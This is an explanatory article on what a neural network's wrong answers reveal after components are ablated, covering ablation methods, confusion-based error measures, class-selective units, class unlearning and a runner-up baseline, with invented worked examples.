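# What a model's wrong answers show after parts of it are ablated

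## What can be read from a model's answers after a part of it is removed?

Ablation is a way to find out what the parts of a neural network do. A researcher cancels the contribution of one part of a trained network, runs the network again on the same inputs and compares the answers. Researchers usually summarize the comparison as the fall in accuracy. If an image classifier labeled 90% of its test pictures correctly before the ablation and 80% after, its accuracy fell by ten percentage points. This figure measures how many more answers are wrong, but not what the network answered instead. A classifier that now labels cats as dogs seems to have lost something different from one that now gives cats all sorts of labels. A growing body of work, much of it from 2026, tries to establish when that impression is correct.

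A component is any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on separately. It can be a single neuron, an attention head (a unit that moves information between words or between patches of an image), a whole layer or block, or a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. The intact model is the network before any ablation. The destination is the ablated model's answer to an input that the intact model gets right.

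### Components, logits and the residual stream

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind today's language models and many image classifiers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (fragments of text or patches of an image) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes these vectors, called the residual stream, as a shared communication channel. The stream starts as the tokens' own vectors. Each attention head and each MLP block (a small network that works on one token at a time) then reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Since every component adds to the same sum, a head in an early layer can influence any component in a later one.

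The model turns its final vector into logits, one raw score for each possible answer. The answer is the option with the highest logit. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials: p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The effect of removing a term from the sum can look different in logits than in probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that logits are the natural unit for a transformer, because a component can easily add a fixed amount to the gap between two logits but cannot easily add a fixed amount of probability. If a model has two possible answers and a component adds 2 to the logit of the trailing one, the effect on that answer's probability depends on the gap. When the logit trails by 6, the probability rises from 0.2% to 1.8%. When it trails by 1, the probability rises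 from 27% to 73%, and the model's answer changes.

### Four ways to take a part out

As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes, a transformer has no blank value for a component's output, so anyone who removes a component has to write something in its place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set two conditions for a full ablation: the rest of the model stays fixed, and the replacement carries no information about the current input. Write M(x) for the intact model's output on input x, and M(x, a) for its output when the component's value is forced to a. The common choices are then:

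- Zero ablation sets a to 0.
- Mean ablation sets a to the component's average output over many inputs.
- Resample ablation sets a to the component's output on some other input, drawn at random.
- Optimal ablation sets a to a learned constant, the one that minimises the average loss between M(x, a) and M(x).

All four methods delete the same information but insert different values. Li and Janson call the effect of the inserted value spoofing. The value may lead the model to treat x as a different input, or it may clash with the rest of the stream and produce a state that never occurred in training. They estimated the size of this effect in the small language model GPT-2 on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero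 ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. Since optimal ablation also deletes all the component's information, they attributed the extra loss under the other methods to spoofing.

Spoofing is a bigger problem when studying which wrong answers a model gives than when studying its accuracy. If a component's output on a photograph of a cat is replaced with its output on a photograph of a ship, and the classifier answers "ship", that answer may have come from the replacement. An average can also favour an answer if the inputs behind it lean towards one. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) guards against this by averaging over 200 trials, 50 from each of the four possible outcomes of the check under study. Zero favours no answer by design, but Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, points out that a head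 output of exactly zero does not occur in training. The optimal constant keeps the output as close as possible to the intact model's, which is right for measuring importance but probably biases the remaining errors towards mild ones.

The choice of ablation method seems to matter more when more of the network is removed. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The score fell by 40.6 under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, a gap smaller than the spread between samples. *Through the Looking Glass* kept only a small set of components and replaced everything else. Under zero ablation, 33% of predictions survived, compared with 5% under mean ablation and 3% under resampling. Both comparisons score only whether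 the right or original answer survived, so neither shows whether the different methods produce the same wrong answers.

A coding error can also make ablation results misleading. A layer's shared output projection mixes the outputs of its heads, so code that tries to zero "head 5" after the projection zeroes a slice of the mixture instead. Huang found this bug in an existing implementation and compared it with the correct version on a copying task in GPT-2 small. The head effects from the two versions correlated at 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

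### Frozen models and retrained ones

Engineers use "ablation study" in a different sense. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes removing or swapping one part of a system and running it again, for example by replacing a custom training loss with a standard one. For a neural network, that swap means training a new model. The result shows whether a network could do without the part, which is a valid but separate question. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, make this distinction for image classifiers that combine attention with another type of block, called Mamba. Earlier studies had compared designs trained from scratch, while Kousar and Zia asked what the Mamba blocks contribute in a network that already has them.

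In a third case, between these two, researchers remove part of a trained network and then train it further. The remaining weights adjust to the removal, and the errors come to reflect what the damaged network can relearn. A researcher can tie a wrong answer to the way the intact model worked only if the weights stay frozen. Even then, later components receive altered input and may make up for part of what was removed within the same run, which researchers call self-repair.

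### The same ten points, lost in two ways

This invented example shows what the accuracy figure leaves out. A classifier sorts photographs into five classes: cat, dog, horse, lorry and ship. Its confusion table has one row for each true class and one column for each answer. Here is the row for 100 photographs of cats, before and after two different ablations.

| Answers to 100 cat photographs | cat | dog | horse | lorry | ship |
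|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ablation A | 80 | 14 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ablation B | 80 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Ablations A and B each lower accuracy on cats by ten points. If the test set has 100 photographs of each of five classes, and results for the other four don't change, each ablation also lowers overall accuracy by two points. But after ablation A the model labels all ten of the newly misclassified cats "dog", while after ablation B it spreads them across several classes.

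The table alone doesn't support the conclusion that ablation A removed something that separates cats from dogs, while ablation B did general damage. "Dog" may already have been a close second on most of those photographs. If so, any loss of evidence for "cat" would make "dog" the model's answer. Ruling this out requires a control such as a size-matched null, which is a perturbation of the same size at the same place that is unrelated to what the component computed.

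Many older studies report only how often the model is still correct after ablation. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that removing one unit from an image classifier barely changed overall accuracy but could reduce accuracy on a particular class by up to 50%. This is good evidence that single units matter to particular classes, but it doesn't show which classes the model assigned the misclassified images to.

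### Measuring where the answers went

The most direct measure is the change in the confusion matrix row for cat images. Under ablation A, "cat" answers fall by ten and "dog" answers rise by ten. But the row gives only totals, so "cat" answers would also have fallen by ten if ablation B had caused twelve new errors on cat images and corrected two old ones. Finding which wrong answers replaced correct ones therefore requires following each image separately and counting only those the intact model had right. The row also can't show any effect that leaves every answer unchanged.

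The margin registers damage before that point. It is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the others:

m(x) = z_right(x) − max over wrong answers c of z_c(x)

Suppose a cat photograph gives logits of 7 for cat, 5 for dog, 3 for horse, 1 for lorry and 0 for ship. The margin is 2, and "dog" is the runner-up, the answer with the second-highest logit in the intact model. An ablation that lowers the cat logit by 1.5 leaves a margin of 0.5 and the same answer. Lowering it by 3 gives a margin of −1 and the answer "dog", although the dog logit has not changed. Raising the dog logit by 3 instead gives the same margin and answer. The margin therefore cannot distinguish lost evidence for the right answer from new evidence for a wrong one, or identify the competing answer. Accordingly, Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, records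 the logit of the true class and the share of predictions that flip as well as the margin. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that single logits also need care, because adding the same amount to all of them does not change the output probabilities.

A continuous measure can also show damage that accuracy misses. In Huang's tests, GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on simple addition, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on copying, where a large loss of confidence might not change any answers. The log-probability of the right answer was informative on both tasks. Probability is a poorer measure because it can miss components that make the right answer less likely, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

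Rank is the number of answers that score above the true one, so a correct prediction has rank 0. Kousar and Zia use it because it doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Halving all five logits in the cat example halves the margin but leaves the order unchanged, so rank distinguishes a model that has become less confident from one whose evidence has changed. They take log(1 + rank), which makes a drop from first place to tenth count much more than a drop from 500th to 510th. Rank doesn't show which answers score above the true one, so a cat labelled "dog" and a cat labelled "lorry" both have rank 1 if no other answer scores above "cat".

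Similarity-weighted error puts that identity back by charging more for distant mistakes. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) places the classes in a tree and takes the height of the lowest ancestor that the true class and the predicted class share. In the invented classifier, put cat and dog together under carnivores, add horse under animals, and let lorry and ship join only at the root. Calling a cat a dog then costs 1, a horse 2, and a lorry or ship 3. The usual summary, mistake severity, averages this over the wrong answers only, and it behaves oddly:

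| | Errors | Mean severity per error | Mean severity per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 10 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Ablation A | 20 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Ablation B | 20 | 2.1 | 0.42 |

The middle column makes ablation A look like an improvement, because the ten new mild errors lower the average severity of the classifier's mistakes. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found that published training methods also lowered this average largely by adding mild mistakes. Averaging over all the photographs, with right answers counted as zero, avoids this problem but combines how often the model errs and how badly into one number.

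The weights also depend on someone's idea of similarity. *Semantic F1 Scores* (2025) tested a similarity-weighted score on artificial data and found that it still worked with a moderately wrong similarity table, but lost all its advantage over ordinary scoring once the table was fully shuffled. A sensible table that measures the wrong kind of similarity is a more awkward problem. For example, a tree of biological kinds puts dolphins far from sharks, but a network that has lost some visual detail may well confuse them.

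The remaining measure compares a model's answers with those of another model, input by input. The other model might be the intact one, a second ablated copy, or a circuit (a subset of components proposed as the explanation of how the model does a task). Raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two observers who are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, still match on right-or-wrong for 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of items. Error consistency corrects for that chance level with κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). But as *LAION-C* (2025) makes clear, it counts any two wrong answers to the same input as agreement, even if one model calls a cat a "dog" and the other calls it a "ship".

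Exact agreement requires the ablated model to give the same answer as the full model. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compute it separately for inputs the full model gets right and inputs it gets wrong, which keeps the many easy successes from obscuring the few informative errors. The measure gives no credit for a near miss, and two models that call every missed cat a dog will agree perfectly on the errors they share, only because "dog" is the usual mistake.

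### What can happen to an answer

A model may still give the right answer after a component is removed. The component may have done nothing for that input, the right answer may have led by enough to stay ahead without it, or another component may have done the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such backups to an OR-gate, where either input is enough. When several answers are right, it is harder to define what counts as keeping the right answer. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a puzzle-solving transformer on boards with two legal placements of the same kind, and ablated the neurons tied to the placement the model was about to make. That placement's probability fell by 0.59 and, in effect, moved to the other legal placement, so a test that accepts any legal move would record no error.

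After part of it is removed, a model may substitute a similar answer for the right one, such as "dog" for "cat". The two answers can be alike in appearance, meaning or type. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) removed 32 attention heads that copy earlier text token by token, and three language models began to paraphrase the text they had been copying. The kind of error can also depend on the amount of damage. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) damaged a model in the style of a brain lesion and had it name pictures. Errors of meaning appeared at moderate damage, and with more damage the model invented words and then failed to name anything.

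After part of a model is removed, its answer can still be partly right. Arithmetic shows this most clearly, because each digit of a number can be checked separately. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) split a language model's activity during addition into slowly and quickly varying patterns. Removing the slow patterns from the MLP blocks produced sums that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the correct units digit. Removing the quick patterns from the attention modules produced errors smaller than 6.

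A model may also fall back on a default, an answer or rule it applies whether or not the input calls for it. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) trained small transformers to look up a key in a list, with a marker showing whether to use the key as it stood or decode it first. With one attention head ablated, one network decoded keys it should have used as they stood and returned the resulting wrong value on 93% of those test inputs, up from none before. It still answered 96% of the inputs with coded keys correctly. This was the clearest of five training runs, and in the other four the highest rate of the same error ranged from 41% to 87%. Ablating the MLP block of the same layer as well reversed the clearest network's default, so that it used 98% of the coded keys without decoding them.

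A single row of the confusion matrix cannot always distinguish a substitution from a default answer. After ablation A, the classifier labelled ten cats as dogs, which look like substitutions because dogs resemble cats. If it had also labelled more lorries and ships as dogs, "dog" would be its default answer, and the resemblance to cats would be a coincidence.

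## Which classes take over when an image classifier loses units?

To tell a substitution from a default, researchers need to compare errors from many classes. Image classifiers are well suited to this because they choose from a fixed list of answers and researchers can test them on thousands of labelled photographs. But most early ablation work on classifiers started from the question of whether units that respond to a single class matter more than other units.

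### The dispute over selective units

Most of these studies used convolutional networks, an older design that slides small pattern detectors across the image. Each detector is a unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored units by class selectivity. For each unit they took its average activity on its favourite class, μ_max, and its average activity on all the other classes, μ_rest:

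selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit equally active on every class scores 0, and a unit active on only one class scores 1. A unit whose activation averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. Researchers had paid most attention to units with scores near 1, such as "cat neurons", because they are easy to interpret.

Morcos and colleagues found no sign that deleting the more selective units reduced accuracy the most. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and its importance was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to be somewhat less important. Nearly all of that correlation came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated. Morcos and Barrett (2018) concluded in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* that researchers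 need to look beyond the neurons that are easiest to interpret.

Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They argued that overall accuracy averages over so many classes that it hides damage to a few. Their main example was a unit that responded to beds, in the last convolutional layer of a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 classes of equal size, those two drops together lower overall accuracy by only (23 + 15) / 365, or about 0.1 points.

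More than half of the units in the bed unit's layer lowered some class's score by over ten points when removed. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls hurt the classes waterfall, fountain and hot spring. In a second network, trained on ordinary objects, a unit that responded to signs on a white background mattered most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. These three classes have little in common except lettering on a pale surface, so the damage seems to depend on what the unit detects, even when the affected classes are unrelated in meaning.

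Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups. For each class, they used a greedy search that at every step removed the remaining unit whose loss lowered accuracy on that class the most. Removing five units chosen this way lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference. Since the search picks units for the damage they do, these figures show how much a class can depend on a few units, not how much ten typical units contribute.

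The two teams' measurements were compatible, and their disagreement was mostly about what "important" should mean. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but it did more damage to each unit's worst-hit class.

Later work added two qualifications. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos pointed out that ablating a trained network can show whether selective units affect its performance, but not whether it needed to learn them. To test that, they penalised selectivity during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) followed a larger network through training. In its early and middle layers, removing selective neurons always did less harm than removing random ones, although removing selective neurons did the most harm in the first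 few rounds of training. In its last block of layers, removing selective neurons did more harm than removing random ones throughout training. The bed unit was also late in its network, so depth probably explains part of the original disagreement.

### Which classes suffer and which improve

Handwritten digits give a simpler view, because there are only ten classes to follow. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network with 20 units in its first hidden layer and removed them one at a time. The intact network got 94.6% of test digits right. The effects of single units varied enormously:

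| Unit removed | Fall in overall accuracy (points) | Where the change was concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lost more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 | accuracy on 5 rose by 5.7 points |
| 19 | 11.6 | almost entirely on 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | little effect anywhere |

Meyes and colleagues suggested that unit 12 carried features shared by several digits. That is plausible, since 1, 4, 7 and 9 all have a long downstroke. But class accuracies don't show which wrong labels the network gave those digits after the ablation. It may have confused 4s with 9s and 1s with 7s, or it may have defaulted to labelling all four digits "8".

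Damage spread across a layer also affects some classes more than others. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) removed a random half of the units in a layer, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. In the network trained on digits, accuracy fell most on 7 and least on 3. They suggested that the network may devote more of its capacity to 7, or may store 3 more redundantly, so that the surviving half is enough. They also checked whether classes that were harder to begin with suffered more. The correlation was positive in all three networks (0.6, 0.48 and 0.26), but with only ten classes in each, none was statistically significant.

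Other studies have also found that some classes improve when units are removed, as 5 did after the loss of unit 3. Zhou and colleagues saw small gains for a few classes, though they found no meaningful connection between those classes and the removed unit. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) report a clearer case in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, a study of a general audio model with a simple classifier on top. When they set to zero 26 neurons that responded to both classical music and jazz, accuracy on country and pop rose. Setting 26 random neurons to zero changed nothing. They took this to mean that the model had relied too heavily on the shared neurons. But when they set to zero 22 neurons shared by angry and happy speech, accuracy on both emotions fell.

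These gains are only an indirect hint about where misclassified examples go. Accuracy on a class is the share of that class's own examples that the model gets right. If a network without its bed unit labels bedrooms "hotel room", accuracy on hotel rooms doesn't change. It rises only when the network correctly labels hotel rooms that the intact network got wrong. So a gain for pop shows that some pop clips the intact network got wrong are now labeled correctly, but it doesn't show which classes any newly misclassified clips were assigned to.

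Ablation studies of classifiers usually record which classes lose accuracy, but only occasionally which answers replace the right ones. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, for instance, describes silencing units selective for categories such as faces or scenes and measuring the drop in each category's top-5 accuracy. That metric counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five highest-scoring classes, so the model's first choice can change without affecting the score.

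### Where a forgotten class goes

Class unlearning provides better records of which classes take over. In this procedure, engineers try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen one of its classes, usually for privacy. Since the model can no longer give the forgotten label, it has to give every photograph of that class a different one, and researchers can count how often it chooses each label.

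In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) made a 100-class classifier forget willow trees. The classifier then labelled 25% of the willow photographs "palm tree", 17% "forest" and 14% "oak tree", so three of the 99 remaining classes accounted for 56% of the photographs.

The unlearning method partly built this result in, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that images go to similar classes. The figures appear to come from the method that the three researchers propose, which fine-tunes the model on the forgotten photographs towards a chosen set of probabilities. It calculates these by removing the forgotten class from the intact model's probabilities, rescaling the rest and then shifting probability towards classes whose output weights resemble those of the forgotten one. The model may therefore label a willow as a palm tree because the fine-tuning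 trained it to.

The unlearning also reduced accuracy on other classes. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) reports that accuracy on maple trees fell from 73% to 47% after the model unlearned willows. Maples and willows probably share features that the unlearning disturbed. The next-largest drops were 7 points for lions and otters and 6 for boys. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny suggests that visual similarity explains these drops too, but they are among the largest of 99 changes, each measured on 100 photographs, and may be little more than noise.

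A model retrained from scratch without the class gives better evidence of which classes take over, because its training doesn't specify how to label images of the missing class. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 without the automobile class and then showed it automobiles. It labelled most of them "truck" and a small share "ship". In a two-dimensional map of the network's internal features, the automobiles merged into the truck cluster, whereas the intact network kept the two apart. Beavers similarly merged with shrews when the researchers left beavers out of CIFAR-100.

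Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also found that, for photographs of automobiles, the retrained network gave "truck" a higher probability than they got by deleting "automobile" from the intact network's output and rescaling the rest. For example, if the intact network gives a photograph 90% for automobile, 6% for truck and 4% for everything else, rescaling gives truck 60%. For frogs, the retrained network's probabilities were also more concentrated than the rescaled ones, mainly on a few classes. Training without a class therefore also changes how the network divides probability among the remaining classes.

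Not every model is confident about its substitute answers. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, measured a network's confidence after applying an unlearning method called Bad Teacher. Its average confidence was 0.96 on correctly classified photographs from the remaining classes, but only 0.26 on photographs of the forgotten class. This result can't be assumed to hold for retrained networks, because Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate an incompetent teacher on the forgotten photographs, which naturally lowers its confidence.

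Which class takes over also depends on whether a similar one exists. *NOVO* (2025) describes an unlearning method for vision transformers, tested on 20 broad categories. After forgetting aquatic mammals, the model mostly labelled them as fish, and after forgetting one group of vehicles, it mostly labelled them as the other group. People had no similar category left, and the model mostly labelled them as invertebrates other than insects. So errors concentrated in one class aren't by themselves evidence that it resembles the forgotten class.

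### Changing weights and removing a part

These results show a lot about which classes are neighbours, but ablation differs from unlearning and retraining because it leaves the weights frozen. After the bed unit is ablated, the model will still label a photograph as a bedroom if it contains enough other evidence. In unlearning, engineers adjust weights, often throughout the network, until the model stops giving a certain label. Retraining removes examples and produces a new network that was never trained to tell automobiles from trucks.

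The choice of intervention has a large effect on where the images go. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compared ways of removing automobiles using a test based on the truck logit. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to separate truck photographs from photographs of the other remaining classes by that logit alone. They then counted how many automobiles this classifier accepted as trucks:

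| How the model lost automobiles | Automobiles accepted as trucks |
|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch without them | 90.1% |
| Fine-tuning towards similar classes (the researchers' method) | 83.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the other nine classes | 76.7% |
| Fine-tuning with random labels on automobiles | 35.2% |
| Reversing the training updates for automobiles | 17.1% |
| Changing the weights most relevant to the class (SalUn) | 6.5% |

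The percentages describe how truck-like the logit was, which is not exactly the share of automobiles that the model labelled "truck", but they still vary widely between methods. In the CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy on the forgotten class was zero for every method in the table except reversing the updates, so accuracy would have shown almost no difference between them.

Some unlearning methods change little of what a network has learned about a class. Dehghani and colleagues took networks that had been made to forget CIFAR-10's horses and retrained only the final layer, using artificial data. In the network unlearned with Bad Teacher, this raised accuracy on horses from zero to 98.7%. The same retraining brought a network trained without horses to 37.7%, so general features can produce some recognition, but much less than that. The Bad Teacher network's internal representations must still have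 distinguished horses from other classes, and unlearning had mainly changed how the final layer classified them.

Unlearning therefore can't show directly what an ablated unit did. It does show that the network detects some of the same things in different classes, and that the network can assign images to a neighbouring class when it no longer separates the two. How the final layer adds up evidence helps explain when removing a unit would have the same effect.

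### Why the class with shared features wins

In most classifiers the last step is a linear readout. The network has computed a set of features h_1, h_2 and so on, and the logit of each class c is a weighted sum of them:

z_c = Σ_j w_cj h_j

The gap between the right class a and any other class b is then

z_a − z_b = Σ_j (w_aj − w_bj) h_j

If a feature has the same weight for both classes, its term is zero, so it doesn't help separate them however active it is. A feature with a nonzero weight only for class a adds its full contribution to the gap.

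Here is an invented photograph of an automobile with three active features:

| Feature | Activity | Weight for automobile | Weight for truck | Weight for ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Windows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low roof | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The automobile logit is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 8. Removing a feature means setting its activity to zero:

| | automobile | truck | ship | Answer |
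|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 8 | 6 | 1 | automobile |
| Low roof removed | 5 | 6 | 1 | truck |
| Wheels removed | 4 | 1 | 1 | automobile |

Without the low roof, the automobile logit falls by 3, which is more than its lead of 2, while the truck logit stays the same. Truck wins because the remaining features, wheels and windows, support it slightly more than they support automobile. Ship shares only the windows and stays far behind. In general, if only class a uses the removed feature d, the answer changes when w_ad h_d is greater than the margin, and the new answer is the other class with the most support from the remaining features.

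When the wheel unit is removed, the classifier still answers "automobile", and its margin over "truck" grows from 2 to 3. Wheels contribute 4 to the automobile logit, more than any other feature, but they contribute even more to the truck logit. A unit can therefore contribute the most to an answer's logit without helping to separate that answer from its closest rival.

By the same arithmetic, an ablation can also raise accuracy on a class. A pickup truck might have the same feature activities as this automobile, including the low roof. The intact model would misclassify it as an automobile, by 8 to 6. Removing the low-roof feature would change the answer to "truck", which is correct, so the ablation that lowers accuracy on automobiles would also raise it on trucks. A similar effect may explain the gains for country and pop, if the intact model had been misclassifying some of those clips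 as classical or jazz.

The replacement value can reverse the direction of the errors. In this example, zero ablation makes the model label automobiles as trucks. Suppose the researcher instead uses mean ablation, with the average taken over equal numbers of automobiles with a low-roof activity of 2 and trucks with an activity of 0. The inserted value is then 1. The automobile photograph now scores 6.5 for automobile and 6 for truck, so it keeps its label. But an ordinary truck, with the same wheels and windows and no low roof, also scores 6 for truck, and its automobile score rises from 5 to 6.5, so the model labels it an automobile.

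Real networks are more complicated than this. In the intact CIFAR-10 network of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, the weights for automobile had a cosine similarity of 0.937 with those for truck (1 would mean an identical direction), only slightly higher than with ship (0.922) or airplane (0.919). The output weights alone therefore don't explain why automobile images shift so strongly to truck, and the features present in each photograph must matter as well. The derivation also covers only the last step. A unit in an early layer feeds many later features, and removing it can weaken both features that automobiles and trucks share and features that distinguish them.

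An experiment on the input gives some support to the shared-feature account. In *The Confusion is Real* (2026), researchers took photographs of maples with yellow, orange or red leaves and recoloured the leaves green. The classifier's answer changed from maple to oak for two photographs and to willow for a third. Autumn colours had apparently helped the classifier separate maples from other trees, and without them the general look of a tree remained. The experiment used only a handful of photographs, and the researchers edited the image rather than the network, but the reasoning is the same as for the low roof.

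Even so, the answer "truck" alone doesn't show that the lost feature was the roof, because truck was already the runner-up, as "dog" was in the earlier cat example.

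## Would any damage of the same size produce the same errors?

Intact image classifiers already confuse similar classes, so the second-ranked class for a photograph often resembles the correct one. Errors after an ablation may therefore look like substitutions of one similar class for another, regardless of what the damaged component did.

### Similar answers without any ablation

In *Improved object recognition using neural networks* (2019), Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 superclasses of five. One superclass, small mammals, includes mice, squirrels, rabbits and shrews. When an ordinary network made a mistake, its answer was in the right superclass 22.8% of the time. Choosing wrong answers at random would give 4 out of 99, or about 4%. So if 23% of the new errors after an ablation stayed in the right superclass, that would be nearly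 six times chance but about the same as the intact network's rate.

Disturbing the input has a similar effect. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) started with 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly. The researchers used one network to compute slight alterations to the photographs, and collected 289,244 cases in which another network misclassified an altered photograph. In 59.6% of these cases, the new label had ranked second or third for the original photograph, compared with 0.2% expected for random wrong labels. Altered photographs of dogs and other canines got another canine label 84.6% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. The percentages don't apply directly to ablation, because these attacks changed images rather than components and were far from random. They do suggest that wrong answers similar to the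 correct one are common after many kinds of disturbance.

Errors can also concentrate in a few classes when nothing has been ablated. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared people with networks on distorted photographs in 16 categories. On average, a network's three most common wrong answers accounted for 63% of its errors, compared with 41% for people. The favoured classes changed with the distortion. ResNet-152, a convolutional network, tended to answer "dog" under one distortion and "bottle", "chair" and "clock" under another. A default answer that appears after an ablation may therefore be the network's usual response to that kind of disturbance.

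### Shuffling the targets of the errors

Caglar and colleagues also used a shuffle to test the effect of which wrong answers a system gives. In each row of the confusion table, they kept the number of right answers and randomly rearranged the other counts among the wrong classes. This preserves accuracy on each class but removes the link between a class and the wrong answers given for it. The shuffle clearly changed a measure of how abruptly a system loses information as more errors are allowed when applied to ResNet-152's tables, but made little difference on human tables. The measure came from rescaled curves, and related comparisons on the unscaled curves showed no significant differences.

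The same shuffle can test whether errors after an ablation are milder than chance. In the invented classifier of the first section, ablation A turned ten cats into dogs, while ablation B turned three into dogs, two into horses, three into lorries and two into ships. Using the earlier severity scores (1 for a dog, 2 for a horse, 3 for either vehicle), the new errors average 1.0 under A and 2.2 under B. Shuffling gives an average of 2.25 for both. A's errors therefore look unusually mild and B's look ordinary. But one row is weak evidence, because a quarter of the shuffles would put all ten of A's errors under "dog" anyway.

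But an intact network's errors would usually pass this test too, as the 22.8% figure suggests. The shuffle can show that errors favour similar classes, but not that the ablation caused them to. To test whether it did, researchers need to know which wrong answer each input was closest to before the ablation.

### A baseline from the intact logits

The intact model's logits provide that information, and a researcher can use them in four steps:

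1. Run the intact model, keep the inputs it gets right, and record the runner-up for each.
2. Ablate the component and keep the inputs whose answer changes.
3. Predict that each of these inputs will get its runner-up as the new answer.
4. Count only the departures from this prediction as possible evidence about the component, and record where they went.

The prediction is exact if the ablation only lowers the logit of the right answer, because the other logits keep their order and any wrong answer must be the original runner-up. The puzzle-solving model in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* comes close to this case. Across 1,000 boards, the logit of the ablated placement fell by 11.4, while the logit of the other legal placement rose by only 0.66. The second placement therefore gained probability mainly because the first placement's logit fell.

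Here is the baseline applied to the ten cats that each invented ablation affected. The runners-up are also invented.

| | dog | horse | lorry | ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation A: runner-up in the intact model | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation A: answer after ablation | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation B: runner-up in the intact model | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ablation B: answer after ablation | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

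Under ablation A, nine photographs went to their runner-up and one did not. Totals can hide such departures, so they have to be counted photograph by photograph. Suppose that under ablation B, the photographs that went to their runner-up were all three of those newly labelled dog, one of those newly labelled horse and one of those newly labelled lorry. The other five departed from their runner-up, with one going to horse, two to lorry and two to ship. Ablation A had the neater confusion table, but ablation B now offers more to investigate because four of its five departures went to vehicles, although five photographs are too few to settle anything.

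A softer version of the baseline gives each wrong class a share of the prediction. It removes the right answer from the intact model's probabilities and rescales the rest:

q(c) = p(c) / (1 − p(right))

For the earlier cat photograph, with logits of 7 for cat, 5 for dog, 3 for horse, 1 for lorry and 0 for ship, this predicts "dog" with a probability of 86%, "horse" with 12% and one of the vehicles with 2%. Adding these probabilities over all the affected photographs gives an expected count for each class. This version suits damage that shifts all the logits a little at random, because a class in third place will then sometimes end up with the highest logit. The strict version would count every such case as a departure.

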